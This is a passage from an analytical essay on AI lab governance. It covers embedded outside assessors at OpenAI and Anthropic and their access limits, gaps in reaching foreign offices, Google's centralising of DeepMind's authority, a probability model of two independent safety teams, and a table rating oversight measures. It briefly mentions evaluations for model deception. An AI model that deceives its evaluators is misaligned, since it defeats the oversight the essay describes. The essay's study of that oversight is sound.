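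Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining OpenAI's tests for traits such as deception. Transluce describes the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can reveal which requests OpenAI refused, and the unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce doesn't regard this as the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

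Contact with staff is the most contested point. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

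These limits would restrict staff abroad more. Someone in San Francisco might start talking to an assessor in the lunch queue, but an engineer in London or Singapore has to contact one deliberately and in writing, and at OpenAI would probably have to do so with the company's knowledge.

It is unclear whether either programme covers foreign sites. Neither company appears to have said whether its assessors may visit an office abroad or question the staff there, and Transluce's terms, the most detailed of those published, don't mention foreign sites. The assessors may still see foreign work, because OpenAI defined their tasks by model and training run, not by office. If the London team built the evaluations for a run, METR or Apollo could find a fault in those evaluations without knowing that London was involved. But they would miss how people at the foreign sites behave. If 10 of the 200 people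 who do a lab's model work sat at one foreign site, interviews with 15 of the 200 chosen at random would leave out that site about 45% of the time, and labs don't choose interviewees at random.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for when an assessor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. They propose four levels of assurance to show how far an audit relied on the company's word. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at the first level and judged that the top two weren't yet feasible. The highest level would rule out significant deception. They also want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true.

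Banking offers some evidence that a constant outside presence changes behaviour. American bank supervisors concentrate on the largest banks in each district, so similar banks in different districts can receive different amounts of attention. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared such banks and found that those that got more attention held safer loans and grew no more slowly. Unlike bank supervisors, METR has no legal authority, and either it or Anthropic could presumably end their arrangement.

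### Bringing authority back

A lab that can't coordinate two centres may decide to have only one. Google has nearly done this. In 2023 it merged Google Brain, based at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, with London's DeepMind, but the researchers stayed on separate continents. The distance complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

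In 2026 Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Mountain View, in charge of its AI research and operations. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project, also moved there from Britain. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up day-to-day management to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and will stay in London. The changes were meant to help Google, whose most powerful model was months late, catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Straits Times' account doesn't present safety as a motive or give any measure of whether decisions have become faster.

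Central authority removes one cause of failed reviews, which is two people each believing that the other approved a launch. The person who decides can also talk in person with the team that built the model, and it would be easier to stop a run at short notice.

The less visible loss is a strong second centre that can object to a release and be heard. London had its own leaders, its own reputation and, for a long time, its own idea of how to develop AI. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure after years of talks. DeepMind had reportedly wanted this partly because it thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. The people who run a branch office can also object to a release, but they owe their jobs to the people they are objecting to.

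Suppose safety teams in San Francisco and London each catch 70% of dangerous models, independently of each other, and either can stop a launch. Both teams miss a dangerous model only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30% for a single team. A second team also raises more false alarms. If each team wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, also independently, the lab delays 19% of them instead of 10%.

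The benefit in this example comes mostly from the two centres judging independently. If London repeats California's judgement half the time, the share of dangerous models that both miss rises from 9% to about 20%. A second centre with the same boss, the same launch bonus and the same bad test may add very little beyond delay. The case for keeping London strong therefore depends on whether it would actually disagree with California.

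Centralising also leaves most of the work where it was. Nobody has suggested that all of DeepMind's British staff will move. Those who remain now have a boss eight time zones away, which makes London more like the foreign sites in the rest of the evidence. Some senior people have left the company, taking tacit knowledge with them.

The safer arrangement probably gives one person at headquarters the final say on starting a large run or releasing a model, so that everyone knows who approved it. It also lets the head of evaluation in London halt either for a few days without asking anyone. Only the chief executive or the board could lift the halt early, and they would have to give written reasons. This keeps most of the speed of having a single decision-maker on the many days when both centres agree. No lab is known to have tried this arrangement.

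### Matching the measure to the failure

The ratings below reflect how well the evidence shows that a measure protects a practice, not just that companies use the measure.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core with certified levels | Harmful adaptation | Weak: a case study of one aerospace company, and mixed results on injuries from ISO 9001 |
| Exact copying | Unnoticed differences between sites | Moderate for factories, from Intel's own figures; untested for safety reviews |
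| Gates built into shared tools | Forgotten or skipped reviews | Strong that blocking changes behaviour, from a hospital trial; none that it improves the reviewer's judgement |
| Liaison staff and exchanges | Lost tacit knowledge and misunderstood reports | Moderate for sharing knowledge, from a natural experiment in India; none for reporting bad news |
| Separate reporting lines | Local managers suppressing concerns | Weak: a correlation among banks |
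| Travelling facilitators | Ceremonial adoption, and repairs that lapse | Weak: mostly company accounts from Novo Nordisk |
| Embedded assessors | Headquarters softening or ignoring findings | Promising but early: METR found gaps at Anthropic, and coverage of foreign sites is unclear |
| Authority moved to headquarters | Slow decisions and confusion over who approves | Weak for speed, from unnamed insiders at Google; none for safety |
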